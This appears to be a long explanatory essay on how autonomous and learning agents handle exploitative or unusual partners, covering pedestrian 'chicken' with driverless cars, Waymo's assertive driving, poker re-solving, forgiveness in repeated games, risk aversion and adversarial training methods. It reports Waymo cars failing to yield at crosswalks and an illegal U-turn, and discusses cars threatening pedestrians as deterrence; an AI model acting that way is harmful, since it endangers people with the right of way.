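*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares an encounter between a pedestrian and a car to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, the pedestrian in the model yields to a human driver but crosses in front of a driverless car. The pedestrian can rely on the driverless car to obey the law, whereas a human driver may be drunk or distracted.

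Suppose crossing first saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and the pedestrian would accept a delay of up to a million seconds to avoid being hit. Stepping out is worthwhile if the chance that the car won't stop is below about 1 in 100,000. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows why a very reliable car could change people's behavior even if human drivers usually stop too.

If everyone behaved this way, cars might hardly move in a crowded city center. Millard-Ball also sees a possible benefit, since this could lead cities to give more space to people on foot. At a crosswalk, pedestrians may not be exploiting the car at all, because US law already gives them priority there, although drivers often ignore it. An agent shouldn't treat people as exploiters just for using a right that was previously dangerous to use.

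*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) applies game theory to the same encounter. In its *Sequential Chicken* model, a car and a pedestrian approach the point where their paths cross, and on each turn both choose to go slow or fast. If only one slows down, the other passes first. If neither slows down in time, they collide. The best strategy for each is to choose partly at random, with a chance of yielding that rises as they get closer but never reaches certainty.

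Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, conclude that driverless cars may need a credible threat of hitting pedestrians or imposing some smaller penalty on them. Without one, a car that meets a steady stream of pedestrians might never get through. Even a very small probability of a collision could persuade some pedestrians to wait.

A very small probability can still be unacceptable across a whole fleet. With the illustrative numbers above, a car would have to refuse to stop about once in 100,000 encounters to discourage people from stepping out. If the fleet had 100,000 such encounters a day, about one car a day would deliberately keep driving at somebody. That person might be a child or confused, and might not know about the threat.

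A milder deterrent, such as driving uncomfortably close to pedestrians, would have to be used much more often than a severe one. Suppose stepping out saves a pedestrian two seconds, and a close approach bothers them as much as a three-second delay. The car would have to come that close more than two thirds of the times someone stepped out to make stepping out a bad choice. Many of the people it unsettled would be crossing legally.

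### A test with a real vehicle

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of Sequential Chicken with a real vehicle. Each of 27 people crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 meters per second, and participants had to place a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them by a similar proportion. A person on board could cut the power at any moment.

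The researchers found 572 moments when the vehicle and the pedestrian were on course to meet. The pedestrian passed first in 57 percent of them. Pedestrians became more likely to yield as they approached the crossing point, and the model fitted this pattern well until they were about a meter away.

The best fit implied that participants would give up only three seconds to avoid a "collision" in the model, far less than anyone would give up to avoid a serious injury. Being very close counts as a collision in the model, so Soni and Fox suggest that people may have been avoiding an invasion of their personal space. Participants also knew that the vehicle was slow and that someone could stop it.

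The emergency stop itself encouraged some probing. The operator used it three times, and the participants involved all said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without the emergency stop.

The experiment supports a model of how people yield, but it doesn't show that a vehicle needs a threat to make progress. Soni and Fox didn't compare their vehicle with one that always stopped, so they couldn't measure how much the threat helped. *Pedestrians and cyclists perceptions of and behavioral responses to driverless cars* (2024) notes that few studies have examined how people expect their crossing behavior to change around driverless cars. The cafeteria results suggest that people often make room without any threat, though people there had less to gain from refusing.

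Some people take advantage of a car that always stops, like the man who repeatedly jumped in front of a Tesla Cybercab. He apparently enjoyed provoking the car, and a more dramatic reaction might have made it more fun for him, which is a reason not to rely on threats. Rerouting, calling for help and moving off promptly reduce what a blocker gains without endangering anyone.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

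Waymo has tried to make its cars less passive. In the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, calls the new style "confidently assertive." He says Waymo needed it to expand its service in San Francisco because overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

For example, a Waymo car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck can now cross a double yellow line to go around it. Two traffic rules conflict in this situation, since drivers shouldn't cross the line but also shouldn't obstruct traffic. One regular passenger had avoided Waymo cars downtown after spending several minutes stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. She now thinks they maneuver at least as well as an Uber driver.

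A car can go around a parked truck without threatening anyone, but some of the other changes affected pedestrians. A man told Bindley that a Waymo car began accelerating as soon as he walked past the front of it. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after it made an illegal U-turn. Bindley doesn't establish whether the new driving style caused the U-turn, and Waymo wouldn't comment on specific incidents of rule-breaking.

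*Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how a Washington Post journalist recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past while he was trying to use a crosswalk. A car that behaves this way is less vulnerable to people who step out to delay it, but it also fails to yield to pedestrians who have the right of way.

Waymo reports that its cars had 91 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers, over 100 million driverless miles. That is a strong safety record, but it combines miles driven before and after the cars became more assertive, so it doesn't show how that change affected safety. Crash figures also leave out pedestrians who jump back or give up waiting. Waymo would need to report both how often its cars get stuck and how often they fail to yield to show that it had reduced one problem without worsening the other.

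### Poker bets that nobody planned for

In no-limit poker, players can bet any number of their chips, so a program can't prepare a separate response to every possible bet. Earlier programs planned for a few bet sizes and treated any other bet as one of those. Opponents could exploit this by making odd but legal bets.

Suppose, for illustration, that the pot contains 100 chips and there is one bet left in the hand. A player with a worthless hand bets b chips as a bluff. The player wins the 100 chips if the program folds and loses b if it calls. To prevent bluffs from making a profit on average, the program should fold with probability

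b / (100 + b)

This is 50 percent for a bet of 100 and 67 percent for a bet of 200. If the program has planned only for those two bets, it rounds 160 up to 200 and folds 67 percent of the time, although 62 percent would be correct. Each bluff of 160 then earns an average of about 13 chips:

0.667 × 100 − 0.333 × 160 ≈ 13

With a strong hand, the same opponent can bet 140. The program rounds this down to 100 and calls too often, so the opponent wins about 12 chips more than it would against correct play. Some programs rounded bets at random so that opponents couldn't find an exact boundary, but they still responded to the rounded bet instead of the actual one.

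Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced a better method in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017). Their program still starts with a plan that covers a limited list of bets, but it calculates a new response when an opponent makes a different one:

1. The program builds a smaller game that begins with the opponent's exact bet and covers the rest of the hand.
2. For each set of cards the opponent might hold, it estimates how much the opponent could have earned by making the best bet in the original plan.
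3. It looks for a response that prevents the opponent from earning more with the unexpected bet, whichever cards they hold.
4. It repeats the calculation if the opponent makes another unexpected bet.

The comparison in the second step matters because the program can't see the opponent's cards. If it simply guessed which cards usually go with such a bet, an opponent who knew the guess could make the same bet with different cards.

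In a simplified version of poker, re-solving cut a perfect opponent's possible winnings by about 90 percent compared with rounding. Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus used re-solving to beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017, winning an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

The poker program Libratus could respond to an unusual bet by working out what it meant for the rest of the hand, without determining whether it was a mistake, a joke or a test. Anthropic's shop agent also improved when it had to research the price of an unfamiliar product before quoting one. But poker has exact rules and a clear score, so a program can calculate the consequences of a bet much more reliably than an agent can calculate the consequences of an unusual customer's or pedestrian's behavior.

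### Risking only what an opponent has given away

Re-solving helps a program avoid being exploited, but a program that plays only to protect itself may win very little from a weak opponent. Trying to exploit an opponent's mistakes is risky, because the opponent may be faking a weakness to set a trap.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm, in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), show how to limit this risk in repeated zero-sum games. The agent may gamble only with what it has gained, on average, from the opponent's earlier mistakes. It keeps a reserve and updates it after each round:

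new reserve = old reserve + expected score in this round − v

Here v is the average score the agent can guarantee itself by playing safely. The expected score depends on the agent's strategy and the move the opponent actually made. It doesn't include the agent's luck, because a lucky win isn't evidence that the opponent made a mistake.

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays each move with probability one third has an expected score of zero whatever the opponent does. Even an opponent who always plays rock loses nothing on average against this strategy, so the agent can't build up a reserve of expected winnings. If it switches to paper to exploit that opponent, it risks losing with no reserve to cover the loss.

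Suppose we add a fourth move, "blank," that loses 1 point to each of the other three. An opponent who plays it against the safe strategy gives the agent 1 point, which the agent can then risk. The table shows an example game in which the opponent seems to favor rock and then switches to scissors.

| Round | Agent's strategy | Opponent's move | Expected score | Reserve afterward |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
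| 1 | One third each of rock, paper and scissors | Blank | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Always paper | Rock | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Always paper | Scissors | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | Always paper | Scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | One third each of rock, paper and scissors | Scissors | 0 | 0 |

The opponent wins back the points they had lost by setting the trap, but they can't push the agent's total expected score below zero. If the reserve were only 0.4, the agent could play paper 40 percent of the time and the safe strategy the other 60 percent, so its expected score in that round would be no worse than −0.4.

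This method lets the agent respond to apparent weakness without deciding whether it is real. It doesn't carry over directly to ordinary service, where a customer and a shop can both gain from a purchase. A shop agent could still use a rough version by limiting special favors to a share of the profit a customer has already brought in. This version would lack the mathematical guarantee, and customers might get around the limit by opening new accounts.

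### Forgiving accidents

In repeated dealings, an agent can protect itself by withdrawing cooperation from people who take advantage of it. But if it responds to every accident this way, it may start a long quarrel with someone who meant no harm.

In each round of the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

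Two tit-for-tat players get 3 points per round forever if neither makes a mistake. Now suppose each player accidentally makes the wrong move with a small probability e. One accidental defection starts a feud in which the players take turns to defect, because each keeps copying what the other just did. Ignoring the tiny chance of two errors at once, the game moves between three patterns:

- During mutual cooperation, an error by either player starts a feud. This happens with probability 2e per round.
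- During a feud, an error by the player who was about to defect restores cooperation, while an error by the player who was about to cooperate leads to mutual defection. Each happens with probability e.
- During mutual defection, an error by either player starts another feud, again with probability 2e.

Let x, y and z be the long-run shares of rounds spent in mutual cooperation, feuds and mutual defection. The game must enter and leave each pattern equally often, so 2e·x = e·y and 2e·z = e·y. Feuds therefore take up half the rounds, and the other two patterns take up a quarter each. During a feud, each player averages 2.5 points, so the overall average is

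¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

Because the error rate cancels out, making accidents rarer delays the first feud but doesn't change the long-run average. If each player makes a mistake 1 percent of the time, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, so the problem might not appear in a short test.

*Generous tit-for-tat* always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and sometimes cooperates after a defection. Let g be the probability that it forgives. If g is too high, the other player can profit from defecting once and then returning to cooperation. That defection gains 2 points at first, because the defector gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs the other player 3 points. If later points count as much as earlier ones, defecting doesn't pay as long as

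2 − 3(1 − g) ≤ 0

The highest acceptable value is therefore g = 1/3. A player who always defects would then average 5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 ≈ 2.33 points, less than the 3 points from cooperation.

Forgiving one defection in three ends a feud after three rounds on average, including the round with the accident. With a 1 percent error rate, two players who both forgive at this rate average about 2.97 points. Forgiving one in five would still give them about 2.95 and would make deliberate defection clearly unprofitable. An agent that isn't sure of the payoffs could reasonably choose the lower rate.

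The forgiveness has to be unpredictable. If an agent forgave exactly every third defection, an opponent could count and defect whenever it was safe. The calculation also assumes that each defection loses the agent only a few points, so an agent shouldn't use it to justify forgiving a third of all attempts to disable a safety system.

Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber studied how people handle accidental defections in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). Participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer sometimes reversed the move they had chosen. In most versions, this happened one time in eight. Players could see their partner's actual move but not the intended one. Each round had a seven-in-eight chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted eight rounds on average.

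People cooperated much more often when cooperation was profitable enough to sustain. Many waited for a second or third defection before retaliating, and these more lenient strategies earned good payoffs. Many were also willing to cooperate again after punishing their partner. Generous tit-for-tat differs in that it may retaliate immediately, but both approaches keep one accident from ruining the relationship.

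*It's the Thought That Counts* (2015), a later study by the same researchers, let players see what their partner had intended. Cooperation rose to about the level found in games without errors. An agent could benefit from a reliable way to explain its own mistakes and check other people's explanations. An apology alone is weaker evidence than what these players saw, because someone who defected on purpose can apologize too.

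### The price of paranoia

An agent can lose cooperation even when nobody has anything to gain from betraying it. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters choose between hunting a stag together and catching hares alone. Suppose each hunter gets 4 points if they hunt the stag together, 0 for hunting it alone, and 3 for hunting hares, whatever the other does.

If the partner hunts the stag with probability q, joining in earns an average of 4q. The agent should join if 4q is at least 3, which means the partner cooperates at least 75 percent of the time. Below that threshold, an agent that learns from experience tends to shift toward hunting hares. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Price of Paranoia* that cooperation between learning agents can collapse for this reason. A partner who is only trying out different actions looks the same as one who has stopped cooperating.

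An agent might try to protect itself by subtracting a penalty for variable payoffs. Let β be the size of this penalty. Hares always pay 3, so they receive no penalty. The payoff from hunting the stag is either 4 or 0, and its standard deviation is 4√(q(1 − q)). The agent is now indifferent when

4q − β × 4√(q(1 − q)) = 3

For β = 0.2, dividing by 4 and squaring gives

(q − 0.75)² = 0.04 × q(1 − q)

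The solution above 75 percent is q ≈ 0.826. The partner must now cooperate about 83 percent of the time before the agent will join in. Ganguly and colleagues print an approximation that would give only 77 percent, apparently because it divides by the payoff spread once too often. Their main conclusion still holds, and the effect is larger than their formula suggests:

| Risk penalty β | Cooperation required from the partner |
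|---:|---:|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 1 | 96% |

Suppose the partner hunts the stag 80 percent of the time. An agent without the penalty joins in and averages 3.2 points. An agent with a penalty of 0.2 chooses hares and gets 3, so it gives up 0.2 points. But its partner's average falls from 3.8 points to 0.6, because the partner keeps hunting the stag alone. A developer who looked only at the agent's own score could easily overlook the partner's much larger loss.

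Ganguly and colleagues define the *price of paranoia* as the total score from cooperation divided by the total score from playing safe. If both hunters cooperate, they get 8 points together, and if both choose hares, they get 6, so the ratio is 8/6, or about 1.33.

Their proposed remedy leaves the payoffs alone and changes how quickly the agent learns from them. The agent keeps a running estimate of how often its partner cooperates, p̂, and calculates a *trust factor*:

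τ = 1 / (1 + β × p̂(1 − p̂))

After hunting the stag, the agent multiplies its usual learning update by this factor, τ. β controls how strongly uncertainty slows learning. If β is 1 and the partner seems to cooperate half the time, τ is 0.8, so the agent learns 20 percent less from that round. This makes the agent less likely to give up after one failed hunt. Updates after catching hares stay the same.

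The remedy also slows learning from successful hunts, so it doesn't always favor cooperation. In the condition Ganguly's team uses in its proof, the result depends on the agent's recent average score. With τ = 0.8, the required level of cooperation falls from 75 to about 72 percent if the recent average is 3.5, but rises to about 78 percent if it is 2.5. The method may therefore help preserve cooperation that is already working, as the researchers intended, but make cooperation harder to restore after a bad period.

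In simulated stag hunts, an agent using the remedy hunted the stag more than 92 percent of the time despite a noisy partner, compared with about 75 percent for a standard learning method. The researchers tested the remedy against only this one alternative, and their predictions for two of three example games don't follow from their formula. In their stag hunt, the formula lowers the required level of cooperation from 70 to about 68 percent, but they list 58 percent.

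The partner in these simulations also behaved at random, without responding to the agent or trying to exploit it, so the results don't show whether an agent that learns more slowly from disappointment would notice a partner who had deliberately stopped cooperating. The results don't rule out other uses of risk aversion, such as strategic risk aversion during training, which doesn't simply penalize variable payoffs.

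## How can agents be trained to cope with strange partners?

Developers can prepare an agent for strange partners by having it practice with them. Population training uses partners that vary largely by chance, so it may never include the one that gives the agent the most trouble. Developers could instead search for that partner by training an adversary, as researchers did for Go programs and simulated robots. In a shared task, however, an adversary can make any agent fail just by ruining the task for both of them.

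### The partner who ruins everything

Lauffer and colleagues call this *self-sabotage* and illustrate it with a small game in which both players receive the same score. These payoffs fit their description:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that minimizes the agent's score always plays E. The agent then gets −1 whether it plays A or B, so it learns nothing from the loss.

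Now suppose the adversary may use only policies that are a best response to some partner. This rules out E, because C and D never score below 0. If the agent always plays A, the adversary can still play D, since D is the best response to a partner who plays B. The agent then gets 0, but it can do better by sometimes playing B. If it plays A with probability p, its worst possible average is the smaller of p and 1 − p. This is highest at p = ½, where the agent averages 0.5 whatever the restricted adversary does.

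The mixing agent gives up some reward for this security. With a partner who always plays C, it averages 0.5, while an agent that always plays A gets 1. The loss is large because the players choose only once and can't see each other. In a longer task, an agent can start one way and switch when it sees what its partner is doing.

An adversary can also teach an agent to distrust everyone. In the stag hunt described earlier, an adversary that minimizes the agent's score always hunts hares, so the agent learns to hunt hares too, even with partners who would have joined it in hunting the stag. Requiring the adversary to play a best response doesn't prevent this, because hunting hares is the best response to another hare hunter. Lauffer's team saw a similar result in the game of chicken, where the adversary always made the aggressive move and the agent always gave way, with or without the restriction.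 The restriction removes pointless sabotage, but in games where aggression is rewarded, adversarial training can still produce an agent that any partner can exploit.

### Partners who would suit somebody

For a large task such as Overcooked, a developer can't list every policy and check which ones are best responses. *Rational policy gradient*, the algorithm that Lauffer's team developed, instead gives the adversary a practice partner called a *manipulator*:

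1. The adversary plays with the manipulator and learns to score as highly as possible with it, so it has no reason to sabotage their game.
2. The software copies the adversary and simulates its next few learning steps. This is the *look-ahead*.
3. It pairs the updated copy with the agent under attack and records the agent's score.
4. It adjusts the manipulator so that the adversary's future lessons will lower that score.
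5. The real adversary takes one learning step with the manipulator, and the process repeats.

The developers discard the manipulator after training. The adversary practices a little with the agent under attack, because otherwise the manipulator could succeed just by leaving the adversary unprepared for that agent.

In Overcooked's smallest kitchen, a self-play agent scored 240 points when paired with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with an adversarial partner found by the algorithm. The agent expected both cooks to circle clockwise, and the manipulator had trained the partner to go counterclockwise. This weakness is useful to find because a newcomer might easily do the same.

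The team also used the algorithm to train groups of agents to work well with their own copies but badly with each other, which should produce different ways of cooking. Without the best-response restriction, agents in the smallest kitchen scored 240 with their own copies and about 1 with each other, because they had learned to stand in front of the plate dispenser whenever they had the wrong partner. With the restriction, they scored 240 with both, which suggests that this kitchen allows few strategies that really conflict. In two more complicated kitchens, agents trained this way cooperated with separately trained agents much better than self-play agents did.

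The researchers also used STORM, a game in which two players collect red or green coins and earn a point if their coins match when they meet. Agents trained with the new method learned to prefer different colors. When paired, they started out collecting mismatched coins, then noticed the mismatch and switched in time to earn a partial reward. With an earlier method for preventing sabotage, such pairs scored zero.

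In another version of STORM, players couldn't see each other's positions. The team attacked several agents with two kinds of rational adversary. One minimized the agent's score. The other looked for partners with whom the agent would do badly but a different agent would do well.

| How the agent trained | Score in training | Against a score-minimizing partner | Against a partner others could work with |
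|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Unrestricted adversary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rational, score-minimizing adversary | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational adversary of the second kind | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The first attack revealed almost no problems with the self-play agent, but the second revealed a serious weakness. The training scores aren't a clean measure of how much robustness reduces performance, because the last two agents were scored with partners chosen to be difficult.

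The team also tested self-play agents on simplified versions of Hanabi. Agents from different training runs cooperated much better when the researchers simply encouraged more random play during training. These versions may have left less room for private codes, so they are a weaker test than the kitchens.

Rational policy gradient prepares an agent for partners whose habits make sense but clash with its own. It took about three times as long to train as the unrestricted version, and nobody has proved that it always produces rational partners. Its definition of "rational" can also include sabotage. If one cook makes it impossible to serve any soup, the other scores zero whatever they do, so every policy, including sabotage, is a best response to that cook. The algorithm may avoid such cases in practice because the adversary learns nothing from a partner with whom every action scores the same.

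### Looking for room to improve

Another way to discourage sabotage is to reward the adversary for the agent's *regret*, which is how much better someone else could have done with the same partner:

Regret = score of the best response to this partner − score of the agent with this partner

In the small game above, playing E now gains the adversary nothing, since nobody can score more than −1 with a partner who plays E. Using regret also weakens the incentive to distrust partners. In the stag hunt, an agent that always hunts hares has a regret of 1 with a partner who hunts the stag, because it gets 3 points when it could have had 4. An agent that always hunts the stag has a regret of 3 with a hare hunter. Hunting the stag a quarter of the time limits the regret to 0.75 with either partner, whereas an agent that only maximized its worst possible score would never hunt the stag.

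The adversary can still earn reward through some kinds of sabotage. For example, a partner could cooperate with anyone who gives a secret signal and block everyone else. Someone who knows the signal would do very well with this partner, so an agent that doesn't know it has high regret. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by also rewarding the adversary for remaining a partner somebody could succeed with. It measures this from situations that come up during play as well as from the start of the game, so a partner can't behave well at first and become impossible to work with later.

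A number λ sets how much this competence counts. In a simpler version that measures it only from the start, the researchers prove that the best score anyone can get with the finished partner is at least

(λ × highest possible score + lowest possible score) / (λ + 1)

Here the highest possible score is the best team's score, and the lowest is the current agent's score with its worst partner. If these were 200 and 0, for example, λ = 1 would guarantee a partner with whom some agent can score 100, and λ = 3 would raise this to 150. The full method has a similar guarantee.

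To check that the method prevents sabotage, the team used a five-step game that either player could end at any time, with a loss for both. When they measured regret only from the start, the adversary became almost certain to end the game in more than a third of the possible situations. With the full method, it almost never ended the game in any situation.

The agent practices with every partner found so far, then the software searches for a new partner that exposes the agent's remaining weaknesses. In tests with unfamiliar partners, this agent had a higher average score than agents trained with six other methods in five of six tasks. The exception was a kitchen where each cook can work alone. Training with partners that simply minimized the score worked best there, but it did worst in the two tasks where the players most need each other. Hostile training partners can teach an agent to rely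 on itself, which helps only if it can do the job alone.

The most cooperative partners weren't always the best to train with, either. In one kitchen, agents did best with new partners when their training put a moderate emphasis on competence, although a stronger emphasis made the training itself go more smoothly.

ROTATE covers unfamiliar ways of doing a job, but it deliberately leaves out partners that become useless. Wang, Rahman and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that stops for the rest of the game if anyone gets too close. ROTATE would discourage such training partners, because nobody can finish a dish once the robot blocks the kitchen. But a real kitchen might have such a robot, and an agent that has never practiced with one may not learn to keep its distance. Developers would have to add these partners to the training themselves.

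### Choosing the partner and the place together

How much a partner gets in the way can depend on the environment. A child who stands still, for example, can be harmless in a wide hall but a serious obstacle in a narrow corridor. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a training method for two-player competitive games that varies the opponent and the environment together. It keeps a group of opponents and, for each one, a collection of environments in which the agent had high regret against that opponent. The agent then practices on these pairings of opponent and environment.

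Choosing opponents and arenas separately can miss the hardest pair. Suppose that across three arenas, an agent's regret is 5, 5 and 5 against one opponent and 9, 0 and 0 against another. Choosing the opponent with the higher average regret would select the first, but the agent's highest regret is against the second opponent in the first arena.

As training went on, MAESTRO selected laser tag arenas with more walls and racing tracks with more sharp turns. In these competitive games, an opponent that makes the agent lose is playing well, but a cooperative version would also need protection against partners that sabotage the task. Zhang and colleagues' cooking agent, described earlier, shows that varying partners and kitchens together can help in shared tasks, although its training chose them at random.

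### Exploiters in StarCraft

Competitive games let developers use adversaries without worrying about sabotage. The most ambitious example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained it in a league with three kinds of agents:

- *Main agents* try to beat everyone. They play most often against the opponents that give them the most trouble, including earlier versions, and they also play one another.
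- *Main exploiters* play only against the current main agents and look for their weaknesses.
- *League exploiters* look for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

According to DeepMind's explanation in Space.com's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster*, an exploiter's purpose is to help the main agent by exposing that agent's flaws. It doesn't have to be a good all-round player. The software sometimes resets the exploiters so that they look for something new.

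The league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each of the 12 trained for 44 days on 32 specialized processors, or almost 17,000 processor-days in total. The finished program ranked above 99.8 percent of officially ranked human players. During training, the main agents also got better at beating test opponents from outside the league that followed particular human strategies.

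Practice against exploiters didn't weaken AlphaStar's ordinary play. In a smaller experiment on one map, adding both kinds of exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. On the usual rating scale, an agent with that lead would win about 84 percent of games against the lower-rated one. The drawback was mainly the extra computing.

The league was better suited to finding unusual human strategies than completely alien ones. Its agents started by imitating recorded human games and lost points for straying too far from human play. This was partly necessary, because random exploration would almost never discover a complicated strategy such as building and using an air force. But the ring attack in Go shows that strategies outside normal play can also be very damaging. AlphaStar also played its rated games anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study it and return with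 a plan. Vinyals's team says those games don't directly measure how easily opponents could exploit it through repeated play.

A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, describes exploiters that each pursue a chosen goal and are much better than earlier ones at finding weaknesses. The agents also learn to model their opponent during the game.

### Preparing for partners who fall short

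*Strategic risk aversion* prepares an agent for partners who behave worse than it expects, but not for every conceivable disaster. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, have the agent maximize

cautious score = minimum over p of [U(π, p) + KL(p, π′) / τ]

Here π is the agent's policy, π′ is the partner's expected policy, and U is the agent's expected score. An imaginary adversary replaces the partner with p, the policy that makes the whole expression as small as possible. KL is a standard measure of how far p is from π′, and it is zero when the two are the same. It acts as a penalty, so the adversary deviates far from π′ only if doing so lowers U enough to outweigh the penalty. A higher τ reduces this penalty and makes the agent more cautious.

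Suppose a partner normally helps 90 percent of the time, and each time they help, the agent gets 1 point. For this illustration, the solution is:

| Caution τ | How often the imagined partner helps | Cautious score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| Near 0 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 77% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.45 |

The adversary can make a rare lapse common, but it can't add an action the expected partner would never take, because the KL divergence would then be infinite. The method therefore suits partners who are lazier, clumsier or less reliable than usual. It offers less protection against tricks unlike anything the training partners try.

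Qu's team gives an example in which two robots push an object toward a target. Their forces should add up to 1. Each robot loses half the square of any shortfall, plus half the square of its own force as a penalty for effort. If the other robot pushes with force b, a robot without risk aversion does best with force a = (1 − b)/2. When both follow this rule, each pushes with a force of 1/3, so the object falls well short of the target.

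A cautious robot allows for the possibility that its partner will push less, so it pushes more. The robots also vary their force a little at random, by an amount that a number ε controls. The average force of each robot is

m = 1 / (3 − τε/2)

With ε = 1, it rises from 0.33 to 0.40 as τ goes from 0 to 1. The scores below leave out a constant loss from the random variation.

| Caution τ | Each robot's average force | Combined force | Each robot's score |
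|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.111 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.100 |
| 1.9 | 0.49 | 0.98 | −0.119 |

The robots would choose a force of exactly 0.40 if they could agree to do what is best for both. Moderate caution therefore improves their scores here, even when neither partner behaves strangely. Too much caution makes them work harder than the result is worth.

In larger tasks, the researchers train a real adversary alongside each agent and penalize it for straying from how the actual partner behaves. They tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked where players lose points for moving. With ordinary training, all 30 runs ended with one cook doing the work while the other avoided moving. When two idle cooks from different runs were paired, they achieved very little. The cautious agents, trained with the adversary, both worked, scored more in training, and kept that performance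 with new partners. This prepares agents fairly directly for a partner who stands still, because the adversary can hurt an idle cook most by making the busy one stop.

The other tests gave these results:

- In a game of tag, two agents chased a runner. The cautious ones did slightly worse in training but much better with new partners and against a new runner.
- Warehouse robots trained in groups of four and then worked in groups of ten. The cautious robots delivered more in the larger groups, where ordinary robots often collided, and lost nothing in groups of four.
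- Pairs of small language models debated math problems. For one pair, the share of problems that both got right rose from 71.0 to 84.8 percent. The other five pairs gained between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points.

In the debates, the cautious models were better at correcting their partners' mistakes as well as resisting them, which suggests they hadn't just become more stubborn. When only one model was right after the first round, the pair more often ended with both right and less often with both wrong. But the partners were making honest errors, so this doesn't show that the cautious models could handle someone trying to trick them.

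### When caution destroys cooperation

These results seem to conflict with those of Ganguly and colleagues, who found that risk aversion makes agents abandon the stag hunt. One difference is that Ganguly's team considered a penalty on variable payoffs, whatever the cause, while Qu's team penalizes only the effects of a partner's deviations. But in a stag hunt, the partner is the only source of variation, so both penalties favor hunting hare. With the payoffs used earlier, Qu's objective at τ = 0.5 means that an agent needs its partner to cooperate about 90 percent of the time, rather than 75 percent, before it hunts stag.

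The more important difference is the game. Qu's team describes a task in which both players get 1 point if at least one of them works, and each player who works loses 0.4 points. If the partner works with probability q, the agent's own work raises the chance of success by 1 − q. Ignoring random variation, the agent should work whenever q is below 60 percent. In the stag hunt, it should cooperate only when q is above 75 percent. A cautious agent acts as though q were lower than it is. This makes it work more in the first game, since it can succeed even if its partner doesn't work. It cooperates less in the stag hunt because its effort is wasted if its partner doesn't cooperate.

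Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that the same kind of strategic risk aversion can make agents cooperate less or help them cope with a strange partner. In a stag hunt played on a grid, the most cautious pairs settled for hares and earned about 20 points, while less cautious pairs earned about 60. In Overcooked, moderately cautious agents did about as well as other agents when playing with their usual partners. When a partner repeated one action 30 percent of the time, such as trying to walk in one direction, the moderately cautious agents kept 60 to 80 percent of their score, while less cautious agents kept under 40 percent.

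Such percentages can make a cautious agent look better than it is. In the stag hunt, a pair that keeps all of its 20 points still scores less than a pair that loses half of its 60. Developers should compare actual scores. Before they train an agent to be cautious, they should also check whether it can make up for an absent partner in their task.

### Learning during the encounter

An agent that can adjust to a partner after they meet doesn't need to use the same compromise with everyone. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do this in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. The agents learned *in context*, meaning they changed their behavior in response to the game so far without changing their neural networks.

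Each agent played half its training games against other learning agents and half against simple players with fixed, randomly chosen strategies. Each strategy set the player's chance of cooperating in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of opponent it had, so it had to work this out from the opponent's moves.

The learning agents ended up cooperating with one another. They defected when the researchers told them whom they were facing or trained them only against another learner. Meeting many kinds of opponents and having to identify them were both important for cooperation.

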